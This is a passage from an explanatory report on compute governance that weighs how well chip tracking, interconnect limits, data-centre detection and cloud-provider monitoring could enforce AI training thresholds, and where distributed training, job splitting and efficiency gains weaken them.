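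Nvidia had not endorsed the Act when Transformer reported on it in 2025, and was concerned that overseas customers would trust it less if chips were tracked. The company now says it is working with Congress on export safeguards. China objects to tracking on security grounds. When its regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exploring location verification, but by November 2026 the administration had not endorsed the three chip bills in the Senate's defence package, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

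### Which chips are working together?

Ten thousand chips within 933 km of Osaka could be in one building or spread across a hundred. Training a large model on them would be much easier if they were in one building with fast links. The US remote-access rule also depends on whether data centres are linked.

The H100's existing counters measure some of this, and Ansari lists separate counters for NVLink and PCIe traffic. An inspector would have good reason to doubt an operator's claim that a server works alone if the server sent out 200 gigabytes every few seconds, which is the size of the 16-bit gradients for a model with 100 billion weights.

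The amount of traffic doesn't show how many chips are involved, however. In one common way of combining gradients, the chips form a ring and each sends data only to the next. With n chips, each one sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradients. For 200 gigabytes of gradients, that is 350 gigabytes per chip in a ring of 8 and just under 400 in a ring of 8,000, so a counter that counts only bytes could barely distinguish the two.

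Signed configurations could show which chips are connected. Each chip would sign a list of the chips at the other ends of its links, and the verifier would check that the lists agree. If chip A's list includes chip B, then B's list should include A. The verifier could then follow the lists from chip to chip to find the whole group. But a GPU may be unable to identify the chips it reaches through an ordinary network, so the network cards and switches would have to sign lists too. The verifier would also need new lists regularly, because an operator could change the cables after the first check.

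Another option is to monitor the boundary of a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* describes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, where a verifier can watch a whole cluster without fitting anything to each chip. This could show that a cluster has no fast connection to another site, provided there are no hidden cables.

Timing can also help show whether chips are still together. If two chips exchange signed messages over fibre in 10 microseconds, they are at most 1 km apart. Timing checks between the chips in a rack would soon reveal if someone removed one, but not if someone moved the whole rack, so the verifier would still need landmarks.

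### Allowing fast links only within a fixed set

RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance proposes restricting a chip's connections instead of just reporting them. Under this "fixed set" approach, a chip could exchange data at full speed with an authorised group of other chips, but only slowly with anything else. The aim was to let American companies export some controlled chips more freely, because buyers could run models on them but could not easily combine them into a large training cluster.

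One way to build this would be to give each chip a signed list of the group's members. The chip would open a fast link only after the device at the other end had proved its identity with its own key. Replacing a faulty chip would require a new list, so the signing authority would have to keep issuing lists for as long as the chips were in use.

The group has to be too small to do a restricted training run alone. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take:

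| Chips in the group | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 99 years |
| 72 | 11 years |
| 250 | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 1 month |

Faster chips would shorten these times, so the permitted group size would have to shrink with each generation.

The links between groups must also be too slow for training. Suppose a developer has 40 groups of 250 chips, each training a copy of the 100-billion-weight model on its own share of the data. If each training step covers 16 million tokens, each group handles 400,000 of them, which takes 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or 2.4 seconds. The groups must then exchange 200 gigabytes of gradients. At 1 gigabyte per second per group, this takes at least 200 seconds, so each step takes 84 times as long as the arithmetic alone. A one-month run would take about seven years. The developer would finish sooner by using only one group.

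The same limit would hardly affect a chat service, since text for 10,000 users takes only about 2 megabytes per second. Loading a new 200-gigabyte model would take 200 seconds, but an ordinary service rarely does this. Services that handle video, or that split a single model across several groups, would need more bandwidth.

The calculation assumes that the groups exchange all their gradients after every step. If they exchanged updates of the same size only once every 100 steps, they would compute for 240 seconds and communicate for 200, and the run would take less than twice as long as with fast links. A fixed set would then give much less protection, provided the model still learned well with such infrequent exchanges, which the next section discusses.

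## What would working monitors still miss?

Even if every meter, signature and location check described so far worked perfectly, a regulator would have an exact record of what the monitored chips did but no record of any other chip.

### Chips outside the scheme

Most of the world's AI chips are in places outsiders have not identified. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI data to estimate that public research had located the facilities housing about 15% of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 20.2 million figure probably counts H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* describes Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a similar total of about 20 million.

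The located share has since risen. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database estimates that the database covered 46% of global AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch's researchers look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images, then check permits and company statements. The database mostly covers the United States and may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. A government that could demand declarations and send inspectors would presumably find much more.

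It is easier to find out who owns chips than where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. About 1.1 million of the rest belong to Chinese owners, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for. At the speed used in earlier examples, a million H100s could still perform 10^26 FLOP in three days. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so some chips listed under other owners may be in China.

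The proposed monitoring would miss many older accelerators because they lack the security features it needs. This gap is limited because sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments make up most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. That depends on continued growth, so if a treaty capped chip production, the unmonitored chips already in use would remain a large share of the total until they wore out.

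Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis, and it is still an open question whether someone could break an agreement by combining enough of these chips. They would be much harder to track than data-centre chips, because ordinary people buy them for games.

A scheme run by American chip makers would also miss chips from companies that don't take part. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs Huawei's Ascend chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. At the same speed per H100-equivalent, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Outsiders can therefore find such a site and judge its size, but the images don't show what it is computing.

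### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. They argue that finding undeclared chips will be the first task to become unworkable as violations require less compute.

A lower threshold makes little difference to how well inspectors can watch chips that are already monitored. New chips are also fairly easy to follow, because they come from very few suppliers. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But a lower threshold means inspectors must also look for smaller hidden sites, which are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check.

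| Computing power, in H100s | Power | Visible cooling | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It missed four sites in its sample, all smaller than 10 megawatts. Electricity records also become less useful at about that size, since millions of commercial customers typically draw 0.1 megawatts.

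The limit of 10,000 H100s is based on a single public analysis and could be too high or too low. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that even a site with 100,000 H100s could not be ruled out with full confidence if its operator actively concealed it, though hiding it would be difficult.

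Their confidence about the other two tasks depends partly on drastic fallbacks. Inspectors can shut down a monitored facility if they can't verify what it is doing, and governments can halt production if inspectors can't track new chips. Both are technically possible, but the paper doesn't assess whether governments would agree to them.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer may not need one large site to train a model. The previous section showed that slow links would be much less of an obstacle if groups of chips exchanged results only occasionally, provided the model still learned well. Experiments suggest that it can, though less efficiently. In DiLoCo, the best-known of these methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine the results.

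Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate how much computation distributed training wastes. Exchanging results less often wastes only about 2–10% of the computation in the runs modelled. Combining many copies of a model that have learned from different data usually wastes more, between 10% and 85%.

Even so, the simulated developer could exceed every threshold using only sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Small sites limit the size of the model, so the 10^26 FLOP model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single data centre with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

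The lower figures are also better supported. The largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model with 72.7 billion weights. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about twice as much computation, and one of 10^26 FLOP about 200 times as much. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with even smaller models and at most 16 copies, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP.

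Today's laws give developers little reason to try this. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so nobody would spend billions of dollars on inefficient hardware to avoid one. A ban would give them more reason. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that breaking that training limit would cost less than $2 million.

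Rahman rates several ways of detecting or discouraging such a run. The ratings are judgements, not measurements:

| Measure | Against a private group | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

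A chip register works well because distributed training is inefficient and needs more chips in total. But a developer might add older, unregistered chips to a run.

Every site needs people to install and maintain its machines, and any of them could become a whistleblower. But a whistleblower programme run by one country can't easily reach staff working for another government. Inspectors might learn about the whole operation by visiting a single site. The United States and Russia each allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year under their last nuclear arms treaty.

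Most proposals define a reportable cluster only by its speed. Rahman recommends adding a memory limit, which would increase the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites would require more purchases and staff, making the operation easier to discover.

### Splitting work between cloud providers

Even if every chip were metered, a regulator might not realise that several small jobs belonged to one large training run. Researchers use the term "compute structuring" for dividing work to stay below a threshold, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could usually detect it with information they mostly collect already.

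One proposed method first flags any job that exceeds a limit on total operations, speed or bandwidth between machines. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the suggested limit for flagging is 10^24. The method then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, including those that run one after another and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, an inspector investigates.

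A customer could run four consecutive jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, each with a different provider. Every job would be below the legal threshold, but together they would total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Each provider would see only its own job, so the method would miss this unless the providers shared their records with one another or with a regulator.

This sharing is only partly in place. Seferis and Fist expect the main obstacle to be political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* gives this some support, estimating that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But several of those companies also train their own models, so they would be reporting on themselves.

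The providers would also need to know who their customers really are. Ansari describes identity checks that cover a company's ultimate owners and key staff. Without these checks, providers might never add together the records of a customer that uses several company names.

The method would produce many false alarms. A customer that used 100,000 H100s only to serve its users would perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month, which would trigger an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept this because few companies can afford frontier training, and they consider an unnecessary inspection much less serious than a missed run. They argue for the method but do not test it on real cloud records.

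Seferis and Fist think distributed training would still exchange enough data for providers to notice, whereas Rahman thinks traffic monitoring is nearly useless. They disagree partly because Seferis and Fist consider a cloud provider, which can measure the traffic of each job on its own machines, while Rahman considers someone searching the whole internet for undeclared sites. Seferis and Fist also concede that their method would fail if the separate jobs exchanged almost no data. The experiments they cite used models of up to 1 billion weights, and low-communication training has since worked for Covenant-72B, which is about 70 times that size. Their conclusion seems reasonable for rented chips if providers share data, but it doesn't extend to hidden chips that a developer owns.

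### When less compute does the same job

A monitor could count every operation correctly and still give a poor indication of what a model can do, partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10^25 in a year and 10^25 in 28 months. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the fall to 10^25 could take from 15 months to four years.

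The average may also overstate what a small developer gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years with its own figure of about 3,360-fold, or a halving of the compute needed roughly every ten months. Most of that improvement came from the move to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The gains also depend on scale, and the paper suggests the improvement could have been only 20-fold for very small training runs of 10^16 FLOP.

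Distillation lets a developer benefit from computation that it did not do itself. The developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student learns some of the teacher's abilities. The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but generating a trillion tokens with a 100-billion-weight teacher takes only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fiftieth of the EU's threshold. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who warn that a company could keep its large model private and release only a student below the threshold. Accurate meters would confirm that the student's training run was below the threshold, even if the student had learned to do much of what the teacher could.

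A developer can also improve a model's results after training by using more computation on each answer. The model might reason for longer, or write several answers and choose the best. If a 100-billion-weight model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, the answer takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^14. A chip's meter would record the increase, but the model's training compute would stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these methods as a source of improvement on top of larger training runs and more data.

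### Is compute still useful as a first filter?

Defenders of compute thresholds, including Pistillo and colleagues, reply that a threshold only has to select models for closer examination. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then has to run some tests, and regulators don't have to examine thousands of small models. The threshold is probably most useful for catching new capabilities, which tend to appear first in models trained with a lot of compute.

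Monitoring is less useful once smaller models catch up with larger ones. Ansari cites a warning that models well below current thresholds can already pose serious risks, and that lowering the thresholds to cover them would disrupt much ordinary research and business. Ansari concludes that regulators will need to keep adjusting the thresholds and eventually add tests of what models can do. Those tests should give a model plenty of computation per answer, or they may understate its abilities.

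Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models it is meant to cover. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold meant to cover only those models would have to rise 25-fold in two years. One meant to cover every model with a given level of ability would have to fall to about a seventh of its original value over the same period, assuming the compute needed to reach that level kept halving every 8.4 months.

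Lowering the threshold would make hidden training harder to find. In two years, a model that now takes a month to train on 10,000 H100s would need only about 1,400 for the same month of training. That is well below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data centre.
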